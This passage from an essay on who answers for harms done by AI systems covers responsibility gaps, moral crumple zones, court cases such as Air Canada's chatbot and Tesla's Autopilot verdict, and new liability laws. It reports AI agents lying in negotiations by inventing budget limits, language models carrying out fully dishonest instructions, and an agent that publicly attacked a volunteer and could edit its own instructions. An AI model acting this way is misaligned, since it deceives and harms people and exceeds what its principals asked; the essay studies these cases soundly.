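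Rare errors are more worrying. After a year with a good EarSpeak, Saira no longer notices the device. It then begins to miss one table in a hundred. One day it is silent in her own kitchen, where she knows there is a table, and the conflict makes her notice the device again. Naeem and Hauser say that a person has epistemically integrated a way of forming beliefs when it is reliable and she would become aware if it went wrong. Saira can integrate EarSpeak by learning how it works and what makes it reliable, or more slowly, by using it until the beliefs she forms with it are connected to so many of her others that an error stands out. On this account, a responsible user doesn't have to watch the tool all the time, as long as a failure would draw her attention back to it.

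This is a convincing description of skilled use, and it shows that Wheeler's original remedy was too strong. However, the alarm depends on what the user already knows. In one of Naeem and Hauser's examples, a surgical AI proposes cutting an important vein, and the cardiologist using it suspects a fault because of her training. In another, Faiza asks a chatbot where deep-sea creatures get their energy. She knows the deep sea is dark, so she would reject the answer that they get it directly from sunlight, but she might well believe that they eat certain rocks. People often ask chatbots about things they know little about, which is when the alarm is least likely to go off.

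Naeem and Hauser make several proposals for design and policy:

- A system should say how confident it is in each answer.
- It should fail conspicuously, even by shutting down, instead of offering its best guess.
- Experts should be the ones to use AI built for expert work.
- Companies should disclose what they can about a model and its training, and the public should learn how such systems go wrong.
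- Systems prone to many subtle errors should stay noticeable while people use them.

Even under the last proposal, much of Wheeler's point holds for language models, because their errors are often subtle. Stated confidence would help only if it tracked accuracy, and in language models it often hasn't. Making failures conspicuous is a good idea for a device that can detect them, but language models often give no sign of their errors.

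Naeem and Hauser also say it is unreasonable to expect individuals to notice every subtle way their beliefs may go wrong. Drivers rely on the law to stop people from tampering with road signs, and they are not careless for believing the signs. So the duty to check has limits. A user is to blame for errors that a reasonable person in her position would have caught. She may also be to blame for using the system when a great deal depended on the answer and she couldn't have caught any errors. Faiza does nothing wrong if she trusts the chatbot for a pub quiz, but she shouldn't trust it the same way about a medicine's dose.

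All this concerns beliefs, but an agent can do damage before its user has formed any. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared mailbox may have no chance to question its judgement before it deletes the messages. She has to take care beforehand, by limiting what the agent can delete, trying it on a copy, or keeping a backup.

### Less credit but no less blame

*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann et al., 2023) argues that people who produce something good with a language model deserve less credit than if they had done it unaided, while those who produce something harmful can deserve full blame. A student who gets a fine essay from a one-line prompt has shown little talent or effort. But if she publishes an article produced the same way and it gives dangerous medical advice, her lack of effort doesn't excuse her.

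The asymmetry is fair, because people earn credit through skill, effort or good judgement but can incur blame merely by failing to take care. It is still hard to reconcile with the view that users answer for AI because it is part of them. If the model were part of the student, she would deserve credit for its good sentences as much as blame for its bad advice.

Users regain credit as they do more of the work. Clowes and colleagues describe Anna, an architect who develops her designs with drafting software and depends on it heavily. Few people would credit the designs to the company that made the software, because they come from Anna's skill in using it.

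Later in the story, Ilari gets a smartwatch that detects the physical signs of an approaching attack, buzzes, and reminds him of something calming to do. His teammates say he is like a different person. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether he now deserves less praise for staying calm, since it has become easier but his intentions are the same. He probably deserves less admiration for each success, because staying calm used to take remarkable self-control. He can still take some credit for wearing the watch, and people who find it easy to be kind are no less kind for that. But if he ignores the watch when it buzzes, he has a weaker excuse than he used to have and is more to blame if he loses control.

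### Cheating through a machine

The users so far have meant well, but delegation may also tempt people to have a machine do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in experiments published in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die and reported the result, and higher reports earned them more money. The task is artificial, but earlier studies found that behaviour in it reflects real dishonesty, such as fare dodging, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

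Some participants reported their own rolls. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. They could write a rule giving the number to report for each possible roll. They could train the program on an earlier player's data, choosing an honest player, an occasional cheat or a complete cheat. Or they could set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

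PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported for themselves, and about 75 per cent when they wrote rules for an AI. Honesty fell further when the instructions were less explicit. A digest by RANEPA (2025), a Russian academy, puts honesty in delegated reports at only 12 to 16 per cent. It doesn't say which instructions this refers to, but the figure is far too low for written rules and must come from one of the vaguer methods. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, says that dishonesty increased whether people chose to delegate or had to. If it had increased only among those who chose to, the explanation might have been that dishonest people prefer to delegate.

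People may find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the lie, but that can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules. Perhaps it is also easier to lie in advance about every possible roll than to see a two and report a six.

Neither explanation excuses the participants. In this game, the program can earn more than the true rolls are worth only by misreporting them, and someone who turns the dial to maximum profit can work that out. She controls the setting and knows what it will lead to, even if she never uses the word "lie". A manager who tells a sales agent to increase revenue is less clearly responsible, because the agent can do that honestly. If the agent deceives customers, how much she is to blame depends on whether she had reason to expect it.

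Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to language models and to human agents. Participants did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently.

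Human assistants sometimes refuse instructions, which gives the person in charge a chance to reconsider. If a machine does whatever its user says, her instruction comes closer to determining what happens. This is a reason to hold her more responsible for dishonest instructions, though she may feel as if the machine did the cheating.

The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a public post also gave loose instructions. But the owner says nobody asked for anything dishonest or cruel, and publicly attacking a volunteer is not an obvious way to get code accepted. The owner was careless to leave such an agent unsupervised, but perhaps could not have foreseen this particular harm. Once the owner knew about the post, they no longer had that excuse, and they were responsible for letting the agent keep running.

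## What makers and deployers answer for

The owner of Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, did not build the model it ran on, and most users have even less to do with how their AI systems work. New York City set up a chatbot called MyCity to advise small businesses on regulations, and in 2024 users found that it got the law badly wrong. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, it told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and fire people for reporting sexual harassment. Suppose a café owner believed the answer about tips and acted on it. She may have been careless, but the city, using Microsoft's AI services, had put the chatbot on an official website, though nobody at City Hall had written code that made it give this answer.

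If the chatbot was an extension of somebody's thinking, it is hard to say whose. The café owner asked it only one question, so it was hardly part of her mind. The city used it to advise businesses, but the wrong answer defeated that purpose. The model's developer shaped how it composes answers but had never heard of the café. Each also controlled something different. The café owner could check the answer with a lawyer, the city could restrict the chatbot's topics or take it offline, and the developer could retrain the model. A commercial AI system can be an extension of its user, its deployer and its developer in different respects, so we cannot work out how to divide the blame for the waiters' lost tips just by calling the chatbot an extension.

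### One framing, two lessons

Hernández-Orallo and Vold worry that the developer's share of responsibility will shrink. They point out that software licences usually put responsibility on the user, and expect the makers of AI extenders to do the same. They ask who is responsible when a doctor extended by a diagnosis system makes a mistake, and whether the answer differs for a system that diagnoses by itself. If the law forbids fully automated diagnosis, a company can comply by adding a doctor, who then seems to have made the decision. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore warn regulators against restricting only autonomous systems, because companies could use extended humans to get around the rules.

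Archer and Wiltsche, in their Microsoft essay, draw nearly the opposite lesson, that the builders must answer for the system.

The same framing can support both lessons because the two pairs of writers connect the machine to different people. An extender is coupled to its user, so the user seems to have acted. Archer and Wiltsche start from human language, which belongs to no particular user, and then turn to the people who make a product out of it. Both pairs agree that the machine bears none of the responsibility, so all of it falls on whichever people they connect to the machine.

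Hernández-Orallo and Vold also predict what people will plausibly think, whereas Archer and Wiltsche say who ought to be held responsible. Both could be right, because a hospital's lawyers might succeed in blaming the doctor when the developer deserved the blame.

Archer and Wiltsche's conclusion is weaker than it looks. A builder who cannot share responsibility with a model may still try to share it with a customer, for example through a licence. It is also unclear who counts as a builder. Archer and Wiltsche emphasise the harness (the software, permissions, checks and monitoring around a model), which the deployer often assembles. A company that sells only the model could therefore accept their whole argument and still say that its customer was the builder.

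Others conclude that humans are responsible because machines can't be. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models don't take on commitments or treat their outputs as their own. A model may answer the same question differently each time because it selects its words partly at random, but in his view this is no more a choice than any other random event. He concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. But when a landslide does harm, sometimes nobody is to blame. Even if Keshet is right about the models, he would still have to show that at least one person meets the conditions for responsibility whenever an AI system does harm.

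### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers deny that there is always such a person. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in a 2004 paper, "The Responsibility Gap", and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. Nobody can do this for a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings, because its behaviour comes to depend on what it has learned.
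3. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator is responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So if people go on using such machines, there will be harms for which no one is responsible.

Matthias did not think that people would realistically give such machines up.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices reflect theirs. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Sparrow argues that the machine can't be responsible either, because nobody could meaningfully punish it. He holds that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the people killed, and concludes that using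 such weapons is wrong. But if he is right, whoever sends one into battle has done something wrong and can answer for that, so the gap in responsibility is not quite complete.

The premise about prediction is the most doubtful. Predicting a machine's behaviour "well enough" might mean foreseeing the particular harmful act, or only harm of that kind. Nobody at City Hall foresaw the answer about tips, but by 2024 it was common knowledge that language models make things up. The law often requires only this more general foresight. Gervais and Nay (2026), in the Stanford white paper *The Phantom Agent*, explain that a person is reckless in American criminal law if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if she did not foresee the precise harm. By that standard, a company that knew its system was likely to fail in a certain way, and released it without adequate safeguards,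 can't use the gap as an excuse.

The premise about learning only partly applies to current language models. Developers usually stop training a model before they release it, so they test more or less the same model that they sell. But their tests can cover only a tiny fraction of what users will ask, and an agent that can edit its own instructions, as Rathbun could, may change a good deal after release.

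The argument is therefore most convincing for a narrower class of harms, where the makers tested carefully, nobody had seen that kind of failure before, and the system chose the harmful steps by itself. Such harms will happen, but each one that becomes public makes later ones easier to foresee.

Another problem is that responsibility is hard to trace when many people and programs contribute to a harm. Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Harvard Magazine that an agent may split a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct what happened. The victim then can't find out who is responsible, though someone may well be.

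AIhub argues that the word "autonomy" confuses the discussion. In Kantian moral philosophy, an autonomous being gives itself moral laws, which no current AI system does. On this view, a company that blames a failure on its system's "autonomous nature" distracts from its own decisions about training, permissions and deployment. That is a fair complaint about companies, but Matthias's argument depends only on a system doing things nobody could predict.

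### Supervisors, instruments and several kinds of responsibility

Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 with "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", which argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, so a gap in one need not be a gap in all. An act can reflect badly on someone's character, others can ask her to justify it, or they can hold her to account with anger and sanctions. Residents could demand that New York's mayor explain why the chatbot was still online even if he had no bad motive.

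Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also distinguishes three meanings of responsibility: being the author of an act and liable for it, having a duty of care for some task, and having to justify oneself to others. She observes that discussion of AI has concentrated on authorship and, to some extent, justification. The duty of care is the easiest to apply to the city, since an office that gives legal advice to businesses ought to check that the advice is correct, whether a person or an AI writes it.

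Tigard is right that people can usually find someone who has to explain a harm and put it right. But Matthias and Sparrow were mostly concerned with blame, and a waiter who gets an explanation may still want to know whether anyone wronged him. Sometimes no one may have, as with many accidents. That is bad luck for the waiter, but it does not show a flaw in morality, provided he gets his money back.

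Sven Nyholm suggested in 2018 that people should think of automated systems as agents working under human supervision. The responsible person would then resemble a manager who answers for her subordinates' work. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) finds a similar arrangement in old stories about artificial servants, such as the bronze giant Talos and the Golem, in which people give the servant limited freedom and keep some means of stopping it. In the best-known versions of the Golem story, however, the maker loses control of it.

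In "Instrumental Robots" (2020), Sebastian Köhler accepted that AI systems would be supervised agents, but denied that a person who uses one is acting together with it. In his view, she is using it as an instrument, even though it is an agent. People can be used this way too. If a murderer has an unsuspecting courier deliver a poisoned cake, the courier is an agent in every sense, but the murderer is still entirely to blame.

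The comparison works well for harms that somebody intended. If the courier runs over a cyclist on the way, it matters much less that the murderer was using him as an instrument. Nyholm's managers are more relevant to harms nobody intended, because a manager can be to blame for supervising badly. But she is only to blame if she was able to supervise, and in practice the person in charge of an automated system often isn't.

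### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut and made the loss of water worse. Better-designed instruments would have shown them that the valve was open, but many early accounts blamed the accident on their mistakes.

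A doctor who has to approve an AI system's diagnoses may be in a similar position. The British technology industry body techUK (2026) says that oversight becomes meaningless when people lack the time, training, authority or information to exercise it, and that these people become liable by default. It asks organisations to stop using a "human in the loop" to obscure who is accountable.

Some evidence also suggests that working with a reliable system makes people worse at supervising it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, the people who relied on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. A doctor who has rightly agreed with a system five hundred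 times is therefore less likely to notice when it gets a diagnosis wrong, but the company can truthfully say that she approved that diagnosis.

People who are anxious to avoid a responsibility gap, where nobody can be blamed for a harm, may settle for blaming whoever was nearest. This creates a crumple zone, where the wrong person takes the blame. The philosopher David Danks, in a University of Virginia *Q&A*, describes a possible future in which society fails to solve the problem and just keeps saying that "There always has to be a human who's accountable." Viewing AI as an extension of its user can encourage this. If a diagnosis system is an extension of the doctor, its mistake looks like hers, even if she had ninety seconds to review a scan and no way to see how the system had analyzed it.

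Matching blame to control would be fairer. The doctor should answer for mistakes she could have caught in the time she had. The hospital should answer for choosing the system and for deciding how many scans she must review in an hour. The developer should answer for how often the system errs, at least where better training or testing would have helped, and for whether it told the hospital the error rate.

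### What courts and legislatures have done

Courts have to decide cases involving machines even while philosophers disagree about them. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused to pay.

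He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

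The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of a website and did not have to decide what else it was. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is similarly practical. It describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. This is close to the instrument claim, but lawyers can adopt it as a rule for assigning costs without believing that it correctly describes every AI system.

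California has made part of the same idea law. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The rule applies to the whole supply chain, including deployers that had little insight into how the model works.

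AB 316 bars defendants only from claiming that the machine's independence is itself an excuse. A plaintiff must still prove her case, and a defendant may still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that someone else was also at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Matthias's argument depends on harms that nobody could foresee, so defendants can still use his main premise.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with unforeseen failures more directly. The EU adopted it in 2024 to replace a 1985 directive, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and generally treats the developer as the manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anybody was careless. When courts judge whether a product was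 defective, they consider its ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

Even under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has excluded this defence. This is harder than showing that the company itself did not know. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, and loss of property or data. Moffatt could not have used it, because he had lost only money. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people who sue over carelessness with AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the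 proposal.

An American case shows how courts can apply older law to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes a role-playing chatbot, and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot heavily, died by suicide. An article on Mondaq describes how a federal court in Florida allowed several of her claims to proceed in 2025, on the basis of allegations about the product's design, its human-like features and the foreseeability of harm. The court did not have to decide whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. It never reached a verdict on the allegations, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*

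### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay try to explain why the law can manage this. They separate three matters that arguments about AI often run together:

- Status: whether something is a legal person with rights of its own.
- Attribution: whose act or intention the law should take something to be.
- Governance: the rules, liability and insurance that deal with the consequences.

A corporation has no mind, but courts attribute intentions to it. Courts also judge a person's intention by how she behaves. Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he was joking. The court enforced the sale because he had appeared serious. Similarly, a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some legal purpose, and attribute it to a company, without giving the system any legal status.

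Gervais and Nay also tested how far agents depart from their instructions. In one experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. One was told to keep costs low and the other to maximise revenue, and neither had a script. The agents proposed terms that nobody had given them, and they lied, for instance by inventing budget limits. An employer is generally bound by an employee's misrepresentations on the job, and Gervais and Nay think the same should hold for a company that lets an agent negotiate for it. They add that such findings make it harder for companies to claim ignorance. The experiments were quite rough, since an AI coding agent designed and ran them with minimal human steering, but they only have to show that such lies are foreseeable.

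Mondaq lists five proposed factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional. A court would consider how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its makers designed it to win trust, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where the company deployed it. No court is bound to use this list. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) adds that design choices determine how much a system behaves like an intentional actor. If so, the system's apparent purposefulness is evidence about its developer.

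Separating status from attribution is useful because it lets people take a machine's behaviour seriously without treating the machine as a person. Truthdig warns that making AI systems legal persons would allow "responsibility laundering", in which owners blame the agent, and Gervais and Nay's approach avoids that. But it does not settle which human the behaviour should be attributed to. If a small shop rents a negotiating agent from one company, the agent runs on another company's model, and it lies in a negotiation, the counterparty can reasonably hold the shop to the deal, but the shop may still think that the developer should pay for the lies. Gervais and Nay also doubt that criminal law can do much here, since punishment requires a guilty mind and stretching that requirement too far would discredit it.

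### Hilbert's five layers

The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal for dividing responsibility among humans, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 by Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis. Hilbert sorts the human choices behind an AI system into five layers: the objective the system pursues, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and continuing care once it is in use. At each layer, a court would ask whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility.

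Moffatt's case would look like this:

| Layer | What happened | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Somebody decided what counted as a good answer, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no account of this. | Unknown |
| Training | Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked or who had made it. | Unknown |
| Deployment | Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website and did not make sure that its answers matched the fare policy. | Air Canada |
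| User's instructions | Moffatt asked an ordinary question and followed the answer. | Nobody, since he did nothing wrong |
| Continuing care | An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline still refused to pay. | Air Canada |

The result agrees with the tribunal's. The layers add little in a case this simple, since Moffatt had dealt only with Air Canada and did not need to know who else was involved. If an outside company had supplied a faulty chatbot, the airline could have sought compensation from that company afterwards under their contract. The two unknown entries would matter much more if the deployer were bankrupt, or if the harm were so serious that the victim needed the developer's money as well.

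The problems Hilbert identifies include long supply chains, in which several companies' decisions jointly cause a harm, and systems whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. For supply chains, he looks to Superfund, the American hazardous waste cleanup law, which can sometimes make one polluter pay for everything if nobody can divide the harm. For hidden evidence, he suggests that courts presume a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show otherwise. He also worries that later changes can remove a system's safeguards, and that lawsuits take years while systems serve enormous numbers of people.

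These suggestions are sensible, but they mostly concern harms that someone could have foreseen. Hilbert says that every AI "starts with goals that a human defines" and that a chain of deliberate human choices follows. That is true, but deliberate choices can have consequences that nobody chose. Rathbun's owner, for example, deliberately set the agent running but apparently never chose the attack. Hilbert would decide such a case by asking whether someone could have foreseen the harm, and philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps would ask the same question. Where no one could have foreseen it, a compensation fund would help the victim more than a search for the responsible person. Hilbert mentions the American scheme for people harmed by vaccines as one model.

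### How wording affects blame

Juries and voters may assign blame differently depending on how people describe an AI system. Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor tested this in a 2025 study in *Frontiers in Psychology*. Participants read a short story in which a system called Dr. AI gave dangerous health advice. The story described the AI as an agent for some participants and as an instrument for others. Participants then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

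Participants with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible when the story described it as an agent, but those with more experience did not. The difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.032) and came from a single invented story. Participants rated the AI and the company separately, so blaming the AI more did not have to mean blaming the company less. The result therefore does not establish that companies can escape blame by calling their products agents, though it does give them a reason to try this with inexperienced customers.

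Grammar may have some effect too. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. The term is a reasonable compromise, although it would describe the system Rathbun's owner thought they had set up better than Rathbun itself.

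Official definitions of AI have also changed, and Salvaggio (2026) compares several in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision refers only to "explicit or implicit objectives". In July 2026 a United Nations panel described AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or the people who set them. Salvaggio fears that policies based on such definitions will overlook the developers. His concern is reasonable, but a definition need not determine who is liable. California's AB 316 defines AI as a system with some degree of autonomy that infers what to produce from its inputs. That definition doesn't mention human objectives either, yet the law still forbids the people who made or used the system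 to blame it.

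## How far the comparison with cars and phones holds

People who want to keep humans responsible for AI can compare it to cars and phones. A car lets someone travel farther, and a phone helps her remember more and reach more people. When either does harm, we hold drivers, owners and manufacturers responsible, never the machine. Courts were dividing blame between a machine's user and its maker long before AI, often after car accidents. AI also extends what people can do, so on this argument we should treat it the same way.

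The conclusion may be right, but a car is exempt from blame because it can't understand reasons or act on them, not because it extends its driver. A chauffeur also extends how far his employer can travel, but people blame the chauffeur if he drives drunk. The argument therefore needs the further premise that AI systems, like cars and unlike chauffeurs, can't understand reasons or act on them. Even with that premise, it only rules out blaming the machine. It leaves open which people should answer for the harm, and cars, phones, chatbots and agents differ in ways that affect who should.

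| | Car with a driver | Phone | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls each action | The driver, though assistance systems may steer or brake | Mostly the user | The model composes the answer, and the user decides what to do with it | The agent selects most steps, within the goal and permissions it has |
| How predictable it is | Very, apart from faults | Very, apart from faults | Less so, since the same question can get different answers | Least, since errors can build up over many steps |
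| Whether the maker can change it after sale | By recall, and in newer cars by software update | Yes, by software update | Yes, often without the user doing anything | Yes, and the owner or even the agent may be able to edit its instructions |
| How closely it is tied to thought | Loosely | Closely, for memory and finding one's way | Closely, if the user reasons with it step by step | Loosely, if it runs unattended |
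| Training or licence | A driving test and a licence | None | Usually none | Usually none |
| Who pays for harm | Usually the driver's or owner's insurer, or the manufacturer if the car was defective | The user for misuse, the manufacturer for defects | Often unsettled, though Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake | Often unsettled, and the victim may not be able to find the owner |

A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model and still belong in different categories. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* points out that an agent with permission to suggest a reply presents a different problem from one with permission to send it. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, would attach legal duties to an organisation's decision to let an agent act without prior human review. Ordinary driving involves no such decision, because the driver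 never gives the car a task and leaves.

Cars are also the only machines in the table that people need a licence to use. Societies let ordinary people drive such dangerous machines partly because drivers have passed a test, follow common rules and carry insurance. It is therefore odd to use the comparison with cars to argue against new rules for AI.

### Drivers, carmakers and Autopilot

If a driver hits a cyclist because she was looking at her phone, the driver is at fault. If her brakes fail because of a defect, the manufacturer is liable, and if both contributed, a jury may divide the fault between them by percentage. Driver assistance makes those percentages harder to settle because the car does some of the driving and the driver mostly watches it.

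In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but requires an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

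Her family and Angulo sued the company in *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), they alleged that Autopilot was defectively designed because it had no geographical limit to stop McGee using it on that road, monitored his attention only through his hands on the wheel, and braked automatically only for obstacles in the car's own lane. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

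In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) gives the damages as 129 million dollars, with 59 million for Benavides Leon's parents over her death and 70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla's share of that is 42.57 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay 200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla's total is 242.57 million, which most reports round to 243 million. McGee's share would be 86.43 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

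McGee's admission doesn't clear Tesla, because a crash can have two causes. He would have avoided the Tahoe if he had watched the road, and if the plaintiffs are right, a better-designed car would have avoided it too. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and an expert witness for the plaintiffs, said on a Bloomberg podcast that the car's vision system had detected the parked Tahoe but the car neither warned McGee nor braked. The percentages are a judgement, and another jury might have chosen different ones. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had not agreed to supervise the car.

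Tesla also argues that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that manufacturers will abandon such features if they have to pay for the reckless few. This is a serious argument against enormous damages but less persuasive against all liability, because drivers predictably stop watching a system that usually works, and the manufacturer can design for that inattention better than any individual driver can.

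Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, stresses that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which doesn't require them to prove that the company was at fault. It sees a risk that juries in such cases will punish companies that did nothing outrageous. But Hanson Bridgett explains that these jurors could award punitive damages only if they found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Since they did award them, they evidently thought Tesla was to blame as well as liable, whether or not they were right.

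In October 2025 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in July. If the appeals court leaves the verdict in place, they and Tesla want it to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them to $127.71 million and the total to $170.28 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than that share, which would reduce the total to $85.14 million.

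The plaintiffs answered that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict in November 2026 (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

If the verdict stands, it will be a warning to companies that sell an AI system as reliable while telling users to check its work. But Autopilot had someone in the driver's seat. Hanson Bridgett observes that a fully autonomous truck will have no driver to take two thirds of the fault. An agent running overnight is more like the truck, although its owner did choose its goal.

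### Phones, memories and conclusions

The claim that a device can be part of the mind fits phones better than cars. In the United States Supreme Court case *Riley v. California* (2014), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that phones are now so much a part of daily life that a visitor from Mars might take them for "an important feature of human anatomy". Police in San Diego had arrested David Riley and searched his phone without a warrant, finding photographs that helped connect him to a shooting. American police may search people they arrest, and the things those people are carrying, without a warrant, but the Court held unanimously that they generally need one to search a phone.

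The visitor from Mars would be wrong to think phones are part of people. The decision depended on how much phones reveal, not on whether they are part of us. ABA Journal's *SCOTUS rules against warrantless cellphone searches in 'sweeping endorsement of digital privacy'* reports that Roberts said one could just as easily call them cameras, diaries, libraries or maps.

*Riley* also shows how analogies like the one with phones can fail. The government argued that searching a phone was no different from searching other things a person carries, such as a wallet. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2014), Roberts answered that this was like calling a horseback ride "materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon" because both take a person from one place to another. Phones held so much more than wallets that the reasons for the old rule did not apply to them. Someone who says that AI is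 just another device like a phone has to show that the reasons for how we treat phones also apply to AI.

A person's conversations with an AI assistant may reveal her illnesses, her debts and her doubts about her marriage, so the privacy reasoning in *Riley* seems to apply to them at least as strongly as to her photographs. But a phone used as a memory mostly keeps what its owner and her friends put there, whereas an assistant also proposes conclusions. Suppose police with a warrant find that a bankrupt shopkeeper asked her assistant about her debts, and that it suggested moving money into her sister's account, out of her creditors' reach. The plan would be good evidence of what she intended if she had written it in a diary, but the assistant's suggestion is not good evidence unless something shows that she adopted it.

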